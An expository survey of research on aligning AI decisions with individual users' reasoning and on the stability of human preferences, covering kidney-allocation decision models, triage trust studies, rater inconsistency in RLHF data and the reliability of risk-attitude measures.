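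Some of the methods may still work for values. A developer could ask raters the same moral question a month later and check whether those who had been surest were most likely to repeat their answers. But this would measure only how firmly they held their views. Suppose six members of a hospital ethics committee lean towards continuing a patient's treatment, and four are certain that it should stop. Giving the same answer every month would not justify weighting the four over the six by 11.8 to 1.2, because the formula requires evidence that the four are right 95 per cent of the time. Such cases have no agreed answers to check against, so the committee would have to decide on other grounds how much the four members' certainty should count.

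## Should an AI reason the way its user does?

Suppose two hospital computer systems both give a donated kidney to a mother of 35 instead of a childless man of 60. One favours her because she is raising a child, the other because she would gain more years of life. This case alone doesn't reveal the difference, but the systems would choose different patients if the younger one had no children and the older one were raising a grandchild.

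An AI matches a person's decisions if it picks what the person would pick. It is aligned with the person's decision process if it also considers the same features of the case and combines them by the same rule. As with Ana and Beth, an AI can match someone's past decisions and still differ on the next one. Two systems could even agree on every possible case and still work differently inside. That difference would never change a decision, so it could matter only to someone who cares about the reasons themselves.

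Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers need practical ways to align AI with people's reasoning. They define an AI aligned in this way as one that reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and truthfully tells the user how it reached its answer. They claim that some people, organisations and governments may trust only this kind of AI to act for them when the stakes are high, even if another kind is just as accurate. They don't claim that it is always best.

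Keswani and colleagues argue in part that familiar reasoning is easier to follow, and that users who can follow an AI's reasoning can better predict where it will fail. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the first claim. Their indirect evidence includes a study in which dermatologists put more trust in an AI for diagnosing melanoma when its explanations overlapped more with their own. The familiar explanations may have been easier to understand. But a doctor may also take agreement with her own view as a sign that the AI is right, in which case she would trust an AI that shared her mistakes just as readily.

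They also argue that current methods can't deliver what they want. Language models can write out their reasoning, but researchers have found that the written steps often differ from the computation that produced the answer. Simpler models avoid this problem because a developer can see the weight of every feature. But most of them assume that people add up features in proportion to their size, and many people describe something quite different when interviewers ask how they would allocate kidneys.

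### Editing rules and a combining rule

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) designed a model that developers can read and that matches these descriptions more closely. It treats a choice between two patients as having two steps.

1. The person edits each feature, turning its raw value into a score. An editing rule can ignore a feature, count it only above some threshold, or give less and less weight to each additional unit.
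2. The person combines the edited features and compares the patients. One simple combining rule is to count how many features favour each patient. Another is to add up the scores.

If the person adds up scores, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) - \sum_i h_i(b_i)\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two patients' values for feature $i$, $h_i$ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. With the most common curve, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with each patient's score computed as a sum of edited features.

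Some interviewees treated a patient's number of dependants as "none or any". Suppose Grace, who allocates kidneys, does the same. She gives a patient 1.5 points for having any dependants and 1 point for each decade of life the transplant would add.

| Patient A | Patient B | Grace's scores | Grace chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependant, 1 decade | No dependants, 2 decades | 2.5 and 2 | A |
| 2 dependants, 1 decade | 1 dependant, 2 decades | 2.5 and 3.5 | B |

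A linear model has to give the same number of points, $w$, for every dependant. If a decade is worth 1 point, Grace's preference for A in the top row requires

$$w + 1 > 2, \quad\text{so}\quad w > 1$$

and her preference for B in the bottom row requires

$$2w + 1 < w + 2, \quad\text{so}\quad w < 1$$

As with the Allais choices, no value fits both answers.

If a developer fits a linear model anyway, it will only approximate Grace's scores. She scores none, one and two dependants at 0, 1.5 and 1.5, and the closest straight line rises by 0.75 per dependant. That line gives too little weight to a first dependant and adds weight for a second, which Grace does not. Now suppose a patient with six children would gain one decade, and a patient with one child would gain three. Grace scores them 2.5 and 4.5, so she has an 88 per cent chance of choosing the patient with one child. The linear model scores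 them 5.5 and 3.75, which gives the patient with six children an 85 per cent chance of being chosen.

Cousins and colleagues also derive the two-step form from conditions they think an ideal way of choosing would satisfy. Swapping the order in which two patients appear should not change who gets the kidney. The probability of choosing A over C should follow from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. The effect of changing two features of a patient should follow from the effects of changing each one separately. They add a technical condition that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair of patients, and prove that choices meeting all the conditions must fit the formula. If each feature also counts in proportion to its size, the formula reduces to the ordinary linear model.

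The condition about changing two features is too strict for many people, so Cousins and colleagues also allow one feature to affect how a person edits the others. This was useful for a real participant, P4, who apparently considered extra decades of life only when a patient had no dependants. Going from no dependants to one mattered much more to P4 than going from one to two, and past crimes hardly mattered. A linear model of P4's choices identified the most and least important features, but did not capture the threshold at one dependant or the connection between dependants and extra decades of life.

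### What the accuracy figures can show

Cousins and colleagues tested their model on data from two earlier studies, one with 15 participants and one with 40, in which people chose between pairs of kidney patients over ten days. Each person gave well over 300 usable answers on average. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant using 70 per cent of the answers, then used it to predict the rest. They also tested five simulated decision-makers.

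| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | 5 simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-step model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the linear one, and the figures have standard deviations of five or six points. Even for P4, whose rules looked different from a linear model's, the accuracies were 78 and 76 per cent. The four-point gain came from simulated decision-makers that the researchers had programmed with thresholds and similar shortcuts, which the two-step model is designed to capture.

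Grace's case suggests why the gap is so small for real people. Patients in the smaller study stood to gain one to three decades and had at most two dependants, so a patient with six children could not have come up. These two features alone give 36 possible pairs of different patients. The compromise linear model and Grace choose different patients in only two of those pairs. In three more, the model ranks one patient higher while Grace is indifferent.

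These results show that a developer can use a more readable model without losing accuracy, but not that the model reflects how the participants actually decided, since a neural network that works very differently predicted the smaller group's choices almost as well. Nobody has yet checked whether participants recognise the rules as their own, and Cousins and colleagues agree that user studies are needed. Keswani and colleagues suggest other checks, such as recording which information people look at first, or changing a feature that someone calls important and seeing whether their choice changes. For example, a researcher could show Grace the same patient with two children instead of one. If her choices changed, her account of her own rule would be wrong.

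The mathematical conditions also limit what the model can copy. Someone who tends to favour whichever patient appears on the left breaks the rule about order, so the model can't represent that habit. Cousins and colleagues ask whether an AI that leaves out such deviations is aligned with how people actually decide or with an idealised version of it. In terms of the three uses of an attribute, an AI acting on this model would reproduce Grace's threshold and correct a bias towards the left. Most people would probably accept both, but choosing this model fixes both outcomes before anyone has asked them.

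### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues knew of no study that had asked people directly whether they want AI to think like them, so they surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. The first can't accurately explain how it reached its answer. A "machine-reasoning" AI can, but its reasoning may feel foreign to users. A "human-reasoning" AI also explains itself accurately, and is designed to approach problems as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

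When asked, 86.6 per cent of participants said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI if all three AIs were equally accurate. This is weak evidence of a general preference, because one situation was enough for a yes. Participants then chose among the three for 16 tasks. A statistically significant majority wanted human reasoning in five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, decisions about bail and choosing military targets. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software, spotting card fraud and finding the investment with the best statistical risk profile. The investment task is the most closely related to risk attitude, but it calls for a calculation rather than a decision about how much risk to take.

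These answers don't show whether participants wanted an AI that copied their own reasoning, errors included, because none of the three descriptions offered one, and a thoughtful, informed person may reason quite differently from the participant. More detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation came closer to testing this. Over a quarter of participants thought it essential that the AI decide as they would with sufficient time and information, and another quarter thought it very desirable. But over half also considered it essential or very desirable that the AI correct systematic errors or biases. This suggests that most participants did not want an exact copy of themselves, but an AI that follows something more like their deep preferences than their revealed ones.

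Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI. All five ratings were higher when the stakes were high. The rating for a clear explanation rose by 0.80 points and the rating for correcting biases by 0.76. The rating for making decisions the way the user does rose by only 0.37, the smallest increase of the five. So high stakes seem to increase people's desire for an AI that they can understand and that avoids their mistakes more than their desire for one that resembles them.

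A ranking exercise gives Keswani and colleagues stronger support. They described six AI systems that were equally good at matching the decisions participants would make with enough time and information. Most participants' first choice was a human-reasoning AI that they could understand and modify. Their second was a human-reasoning AI that they could understand but not modify, and their third was a machine-reasoning AI that they could understand and modify. They preferred an AI they couldn't modify to one that reasoned differently from them, even though both were equally accurate.

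### Trust and delegation in medical triage

People don't always behave as they say they will in a survey. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to investigate whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to an AI aligned with them as individuals. Much of the research concerns medical triage, or deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can treat at once. Experts often disagree about such decisions, and there may be no right answer.

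*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team in the programme measured people's attributes. Participants played a medic in a series of scenarios and chose among several courses of action. The team designed each question to measure one attribute, such as how far the person would prioritise saving the most lives over treating the worst injured. From the answers, the team estimated a probability distribution instead of a single score, which distinguishes a person who always gives moderate answers from one who swings between extremes. The team then compared this distribution with that of an AI's answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

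Researchers tuned the AI decision-makers in several ways. Some adapted decisions from a library of past cases, while others used a language model whose instructions described the attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) includes an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. A small language model with ordinary instructions treats the thief first. When instructed to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first and mentions that person's greater "moral merit".

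*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from the contractor Kitware, describes another method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and the system calculates which rating is closest to the user's own score and picks that option. Suppose the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 for attention to merit, and treating the other person first at 0.9. For a medic who scores 0.8, the differences are 0.7 and 0.1, so the AI treats the other person first. For a medic who scores 0.2, it treats the thief first. Anyone can check this calculation, but the ratings still come from a language model whose workings are hard to inspect.

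Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, and found that alignment did not significantly predict how much they trusted an AI. The team thought it had asked too few questions, about 12 for each attribute, when an accurate profile might need 30 to 50. After the team revised the scenarios, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for one about patients' later quality of life. When the team rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust for both. Changing the scoring after a disappointing result makes a chance finding more likely, so the result for quality of life needs confirmation from new data.

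In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four attributes and reported a clearer link among 64 military medical personnel.

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far someone gives priority to patients with closer ties to their own military unit |
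| Personal safety | How far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | How far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found |

Participants saw decisions by AIs that were aligned with them to varying degrees and rated how much they trusted each AI. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AIs were aligned on one attribute and 0.23 when they were aligned on several. In both cases, alignment accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

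The result for delegation looks much stronger. A one-unit rise in the alignment score multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI by 2.75, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. Delegators picked the aligned AI over an untuned one in 85 per cent of forced choices, the level Kitware gives as a goal for the programme's second phase. The weak correlation is compatible with these lopsided choices because trust ratings depend partly on how trusting a person is in general, which makes no difference when the same person compares two AIs. But a forced choice shows only which AI someone would rather use, and the person might still prefer to make the decision herself.

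These findings have little direct bearing on risk attitude or confidence. Three of the four attributes are priorities among patients or tasks, so they are closer to values than to what Mainali and Weber call cognitive attributes. Personal safety is the closest to a risk attitude, but it measures how a medic weighs danger to herself against the needs of others. An earlier triage dataset, from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), includes risk aversion among its six attributes. However, it tests whether a model can pick the answer labelled as high or low in risk aversion, not whether anyone would trust a model that did so.

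Matching people's risk attitudes may matter less for trust than matching their priorities. According to research that Keswani and colleagues cite, medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who would accept either more or less personal danger than they would, as long as the difference stayed within a professionally acceptable range. But medics who ignored group membership in triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured his own group.

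The triage experiments also cannot show that people trust an AI because it reasons as they do. Cohn and colleagues' participants saw only decisions, with no explanations, and did not know whether a person or an AI had made them. McVay and colleagues' alignment score also compares only decisions. An AI that made the same choices through completely different reasoning would have earned the same trust. Keswani and colleagues also cite *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) for the finding that people more readily trust AIs that they think decide as they would. But people who already trust an AI may be quicker to think it decides as they would.

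### Choosing insurance for three invented customers

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) studied risk attitude in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*. They invented three customers with risk-tolerance scores of 0 for Alex, 0.5 for Brie and 1 for Chad. For each of 1,000 questions about health insurance, a system had to choose which of four options best suited a given customer. A risk-tolerant customer might, for example, accept larger bills when ill in return for a lower monthly premium.

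The researchers compared an older type of AI with two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-4. The older system had 5,000 examples to learn from. It used similar cases to estimate how risk-tolerant a person choosing each option would be, then picked the option whose estimate was closest to the customer's score. The language models received descriptions of the customers in words. They answered each question five times as the right customer and five times as one of the other two. Each answer as the right customer counted as a vote for the chosen option, and each answer as another customer counted as a vote against it. For example, if the right customer is Brie and a model picks option B three times and option A twice as Brie, A twice as Alex, and D three times as Chad, then B wins with three votes, while A has none and D has minus three.

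Overall accuracy was almost identical, at 89.2 per cent for the older system, 89.5 for GPT-5 and 89.2 for GPT-4. The language models were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad, the customers with extreme risk tolerances, but considerably worse for Brie, whose tolerance is moderate. If they scored close to 100 per cent for Alex and Chad, they must have scored only about 70 for Brie, and the older system did better for her. Mainali and colleagues suspect that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe in words that don't also fit the extremes, whereas a numerical system can use a value such as 0.5 or 0.4 directly. This could be a serious weakness for Clatterbuck and colleagues' proposal to sort users into five risk classes, since three of the five lie between the extremes.

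The study involved no real customers. The correct answers came from a neural network that the researchers trained to assign a level of risk tolerance to each option. They therefore tested whether a system can act on a risk attitude that someone else has already measured. They did not test whether Brie would be happy with her insurance, or whether she would trust the system more than one that found her the cheapest cover on average.

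### Advisers and delegates

Critics of aligning AI with human reasoning hold that people should judge an AI by its performance, not by how much they trust it, and that an AI that thinks differently may notice errors its user misses. Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and so does her AI. If the AI makes exactly the same mistakes, the two never disagree, and she learns nothing from its agreement. If its mistakes are unrelated to hers, they disagree on about 32 questions, including about 16 of her 20 errors. When they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time.

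A doctor who wants a second opinion has good reason to prefer an AI that reasons differently from her. But she benefits only if she can tell who is right when they disagree. Keswani and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether people and AI systems do better together.

Their case is stronger when the AI acts alone. If the doctor has left a decision to the AI while she operates on someone else, nobody compares its answer with hers. On 32 of those 100 questions, the AI will do something she would not have done, and she may never find out. If the questions have right answers, such as whether a kidney is compatible with a patient, this shouldn't trouble her, because the AI is right as often as she is. But if the choice is between a parent and a patient with more years to gain, there is no answer to check against. The best available standard may be what she would decide with time to think,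 and an AI that shares her reasons is more likely to meet it in cases neither has seen before.

Other critics expect an AI that imitates human reasoning to be less accurate. Keswani and colleagues reply that, in principle, it need not be, and they cite Cousins and colleagues' results. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy in the kidney study meant predicting what each participant would choose. The results therefore don't show whether a doctor's way of diagnosing melanoma is as reliable as a method she would find unfamiliar.

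Even in delegation, other people's interests matter as well as the user's trust. An AI that copies a medic's preference for her own unit may well earn her trust, but casualties from other units have good reason to object. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases, for example by giving low priority to severely disabled patients when a medic cares strongly about quality of life. They want medical standards to limit how far an AI can adapt to one person.

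Users' choices may also conflict with how they say they decide. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values a variety of educational backgrounds but strongly favours graduates of elite universities. An AI trained on her choices would copy a pattern she rejects, while one that followed her stated rule would decide differently from her. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or her decisions. She may not know yet, since people sometimes need time or practice to discover how they want to decide, and until she does, she has no settled way of reasoning for an AI to share.

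## Whether human preferences are stable enough to learn from

An AI system that learns from people's choices or ratings depends on their preferences staying much the same. If someone picks one answer today and another tomorrow, they may have made a mistake, guessed, responded to the wording of the question, or changed their mind. Researchers call all of these instability, but each needs a different remedy.

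### Four kinds of instability

Random error occurs when someone has a settled preference but fails to express it, for example because she misreads a label. Errors in different directions tend to cancel out, so a system can reduce their effect by collecting more answers.

Framing effects don't cancel out, because a particular wording pushes most people the same way. In the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, most people preferred a programme with a certain outcome when they read about lives saved, but a gamble when they read about deaths. The method of asking also matters. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people chose between two bets and also put a price on each. Given a pair such as a 90 per cent chance of $10 and a 10 per cent chance of $90, people often choose the first but put a higher price on the second. An assistant that learned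 from their choices would therefore buy them a different bet than an assistant that learned from their prices.

In a 1995 review, Slovic concluded that people often have no complete ranking of options before they are asked. They form a constructed preference while answering, based on whatever considerations stand out at the time. The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of political opinions, in which a person holds many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answers from those that come to mind. If three-quarters of her considerations favour a policy and she answers from one at random, she will support it 75 per cent of the time.

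Preferences can also actually change, as when a new parent becomes more careful with money. The old answers were accurate when given, but a system should replace them with the new ones instead of averaging the two.

Finally, a person may have no view at all and answer only because someone asked. The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to these non-attitudes in 1964, after comparing people's answers to the same political questions at different times. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlations were so low on several issues that many people seemed to be answering at random. Later researchers suggested that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that answers shift a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Repeating a question after different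 intervals helps to tell non-attitudes from real change. If views change gradually, answers a week apart should agree much better than answers ten years apart, while people with no view will contradict themselves even after a week.

Suppose 75 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B in a single round of questions. Any of the following could be true, and only a second round would show which.

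| What produces the 75 per cent | Raters who repeat their answer to the same question | Raters who repeat it when the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater leans towards A and picks it 75% of the time | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Three-quarters always pick A and a quarter always pick B | 100% | 100% |
| Half always pick A, and half have no view and pick at random | 75% | 75% |
| Half always pick A, and half follow the wording, which favours A in one version and B in the other | 100% | 50% |

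In the last row, half the raters see each version first. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, raters rarely rate the same output twice in the most widely used RLHF datasets. A reward model trained on such data would learn the same preference for A in all four cases.

### What raters' answers express

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four types and argue that developers should find out whether the answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

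| Type of answer | What lies behind it | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, which may not carry over to other contexts | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
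| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though sometimes a weakly formed one | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to tell the types apart. Developers can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same underlying value. None of these tests detects raters who interpret a question differently but consistently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may answer consistently, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

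They then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. The first, PRISM, contains people's ratings of AI answers in conversations. The researchers paired very similar prompts whose answers the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Their totals conflict, with the main results giving 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20 per cent, and an appendix giving about 55 per cent of nearly 44,000 pairs. Neither figure measures instability well, because people may reasonably give different scores to different answers. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the same prompt had received different AI answers.

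The researchers therefore narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had twice rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

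These labels depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain it, but a careless click could have produced the same scores. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the results cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Even if the labels are right, they give limited support to the paper's main concern, which is about value judgments, because all 25 non-attitudes involved pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values.

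The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of English-language prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words, and compared the scores each person gave to the two versions.

| Request | Average scores for the two versions | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
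|---|---|---|
| Public facts about executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in a piece of software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The last two requests have similar rates of inconsistency but different consequences for training. With the software request, people's differences nearly cancelled out, so a reward model trained on the averages would treat the two versions alike. With the reactor request, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding more raters would not remove that gap. The gap may not be purely a framing effect, though, because one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, and some raters may have thought the first more dangerous. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

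### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens to the overall results when developers leave out inconsistent raters. Nobody in *PluriHarms* had rated the same prompt twice, so they used an indirect measure. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

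The random sets contained as many scores as the theme did. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Raters below the median on this measure, the more consistent half, scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than raters above it. If the halves are the same size, the overall average lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half raises it by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the full 13.2 points as the shift in average ratings from filtering out inconsistent raters.

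The researchers also report that filtering changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They simulated small rating projects by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. In an appendix, they count 17 prompts whose verdict flipped when they drew only from the more consistent raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent ones. The choice of raters therefore matters when there are only five. But the new verdicts were not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

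One reason for doubt is that the measure can class people as inconsistent for noticing differences between prompts. Suppose two raters score five requests about privacy, ranging from harmless to very invasive. One gives them 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100 (a variance of 14), and the other gives them 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 (a variance of 1,170). If random sets of either rater's scores have an average variance of 1,000, the first rater has a ratio of 0.01 and the second a ratio of 1.17. The filter would keep the first rater and remove the second, even if the second would give exactly the same scores next week. This may also partly explain why the more consistent raters were stricter, since someone who scores everything in a theme close to 100 will have a low variance.

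Filtering can remove legitimate ambivalence too. One person gave the two versions of the software request scores of 93 and 12. She may have thought of criminals when she read one and of security researchers when she read the other, and both are relevant. If developers remove everyone like her, the remaining raters will see only one side, and the reward model will score a hard case as if it were easy. That defence doesn't apply to someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100. It therefore seems better to exclude questions on which people have no preference to express than to exclude people who waver on difficult ones. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves suggest giving partly consistent answers less weight instead of discarding them.

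Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost nothing about why some raters were more inconsistent than others. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore probably not exclude a particular age group or political side, although in this dataset it would mainly remove the more lenient raters.

Repeating questions would be a more direct test, and it need not cost much. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each costs $5,000, and repeating 5 per cent of them adds $250.

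### The same moral choice, twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, using choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, in which each of the six pairs appeared twice per session.

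Stability here means the share of occasions on which a person chose the patient she picked more often. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, stability was at least 99 per cent, which suggests that careless slips were rare. When people disagreed about a pair, average stability fell to between 86 and 90 per cent. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

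Even a stability of 86 per cent causes trouble for surveys that ask each question once. If someone picks patient A 86 per cent of the time, two of her answers to the same question will disagree 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The best possible model of her would always predict A, and it would still get 14 per cent of her answers wrong.

However, most participants did seem to have a view. The measure counts how often a participant chose whichever patient they picked more, so someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59 per cent on average. The averages for disputed pairs were far above that, although a few individuals scored only 50 per cent.

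Close choices seem to explain the changes better than haste does. For one disputed pair, people took longer to give their less usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than their usual one (9.1 seconds). Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as years of life gained, then calculated a priority score for each patient. As the Boltzmann rule predicts, answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 for the disputed pairs.

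The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on 80 per cent of pairs. Much of the disagreement came from having only 60 answers per session, because even models fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed on only 89 per cent. The remaining nine or so percentage points may reflect changes in how people decided. Models of different people agreed on 73 per cent, but the gap between 73 and 80 per cent understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other. The researchers fitted the models in that comparison to all of each person's sessions, which made them less noisy and raised their agreement.

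### Unstable people and unstable reward models

A reward model's rankings can be unstable even when people's preferences are stable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines this problem as a change in wording that reverses the model's ranking but not people's. In one example, a reward model correctly ranks the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on 2 August 1776 above the answer that it was signed on 4 July. The researchers then add a warning to the first answer that it may be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the second saying that it is helpful and safe. The model's ranking reverses, although the dates in the answers are the same.

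This is a fault in the model, and asking raters again would not correct it. Conversely, a reward model that always gave the same content the same score could still be reproducing its raters' non-attitudes. Telling the two problems apart requires knowing that people's own ranking stays the same. That should be tested rather than assumed, because a rater who saw the reactor prompts without knowing the date might well be put off by a warning.

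### Are attributes any steadier?

If people's particular preferences vary, a system might do better to learn the attributes behind them. Mainali and Weber require only that an attribute be semi-stable. Researchers have tested risk attitude more thoroughly than any other attribute.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data from 579,114 people who had answered the same questions at least twice, on 358 measures of risk preference. It divided the measures into self-reported propensity, such as a rating of one's willingness to take risks; self-reported frequency, such as how often someone drinks alcohol; and behavioural tasks, such as choices between lotteries. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores not due to random error, averaged 0.61 for propensity, 0.60 for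 frequency and 0.25 for behavioural tasks.

An unreliable score exaggerates how unusual a person is, because people with extreme scores have often had errors in that direction. The standard correction moves the estimate towards the average:

$$\text{best estimate} = \text{average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{score} - \text{average})$$

If scores and errors both follow a bell curve, the correction has this effect for a woman who scores one standard deviation above average for risk-taking.

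| | Self-reported propensity | Behavioural task |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Best estimate of her position | 0.61 standard deviations above average | 0.25 standard deviations above average |
| Chance that she is above average at all | 89% | 72% |

This affects Clatterbuck and colleagues' plan to sort users into five classes by a rating from 0 to 10. If the average rating is 5 and a traveller rates herself 1, the best estimate of her attitude is 5 − 0.61 × 4, or about 2.6. An assistant that took the 1 at face value might send her to the airport six hours early when a less extreme class would have suited her better. For an equally extreme result from one behavioural task, the best estimate would be 4, which is only slightly cautious.

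A developer could make the behavioural measure more reliable by repeating it. If the errors on different occasions are independent, about five sessions together would be as reliable as one self-report. This is one advantage of observing someone over months instead of testing her once during setup.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Ellis and Huang's experiment. In that experiment, choices between lotteries predicted people's later choices slightly better than their written instructions did. Ellis and Huang's subjects made both sets of choices in one sitting and in the same kind of task, while Bagaïni and colleagues compared people's answers over intervals of up to 20 years. A written instruction about lotteries also differs from a general rating of one's willingness to take risks.

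The measures also agree poorly. The average correlation between any two was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or lower. Random error alone can't account for this. If a self-report with a reliability of 0.61 and a behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25 correlate at 0.1, removing the error from both would raise the correlation only to about 0.26. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed. A self-report may therefore reliably measure something that has little to do with how people choose between lotteries.

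So a measure's reliability isn't enough reason to choose it. An assistant that picks investments should learn mainly from decisions about investments, provided it has seen enough of them to average out the errors. A general self-rating may be more useful when the assistant has no record of the person's decisions. It is less certain that such a rating predicts important decisions. Bagaïni and colleagues found few studies that tested this, although some support self-reports.

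Even self-reports become somewhat less accurate over time. People's answers matched less closely the more time passed between them, and self-rated propensity was most stable in middle age. An assistant should probably recheck a user's attitude sooner if it was measured at age 20 than at 50.

### Changes from one day to the next

In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) looked for much faster changes by surveying people in the Netherlands every day in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic took hold, and on most days in December. Participants made 20 decisions about how to split €10,000 between an earlier payment and a later one. The researchers varied the interest rate, the delay and the chance of receiving the later payment, and used the decisions to estimate each person's risk aversion and patience.

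People who answered on days when hospital admissions had risen sharply were more risk-averse and more patient. When the daily change in admissions was two standard deviations higher, the risk-aversion parameter rose from 1.687 to 1.774 and the yearly discount rate fell from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent. Goossens and Knoef suggest that fear and uncertainty may explain this, though they had only yearly data on both.

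The change in risk aversion is small. If someone's utility depended only on the prizes, an even chance of €10,000 or €20,000 would fall in value from about €13,580 to €13,510. This change between days is also far smaller than the ordinary variation between people, since the middle half of the population ranged from 1.28 to 2.34 on the same parameter. The change in patience matters more. A payment of €10,000 in five years would be worth about €8,930 today at the higher discount rate and €9,610 at the lower one.

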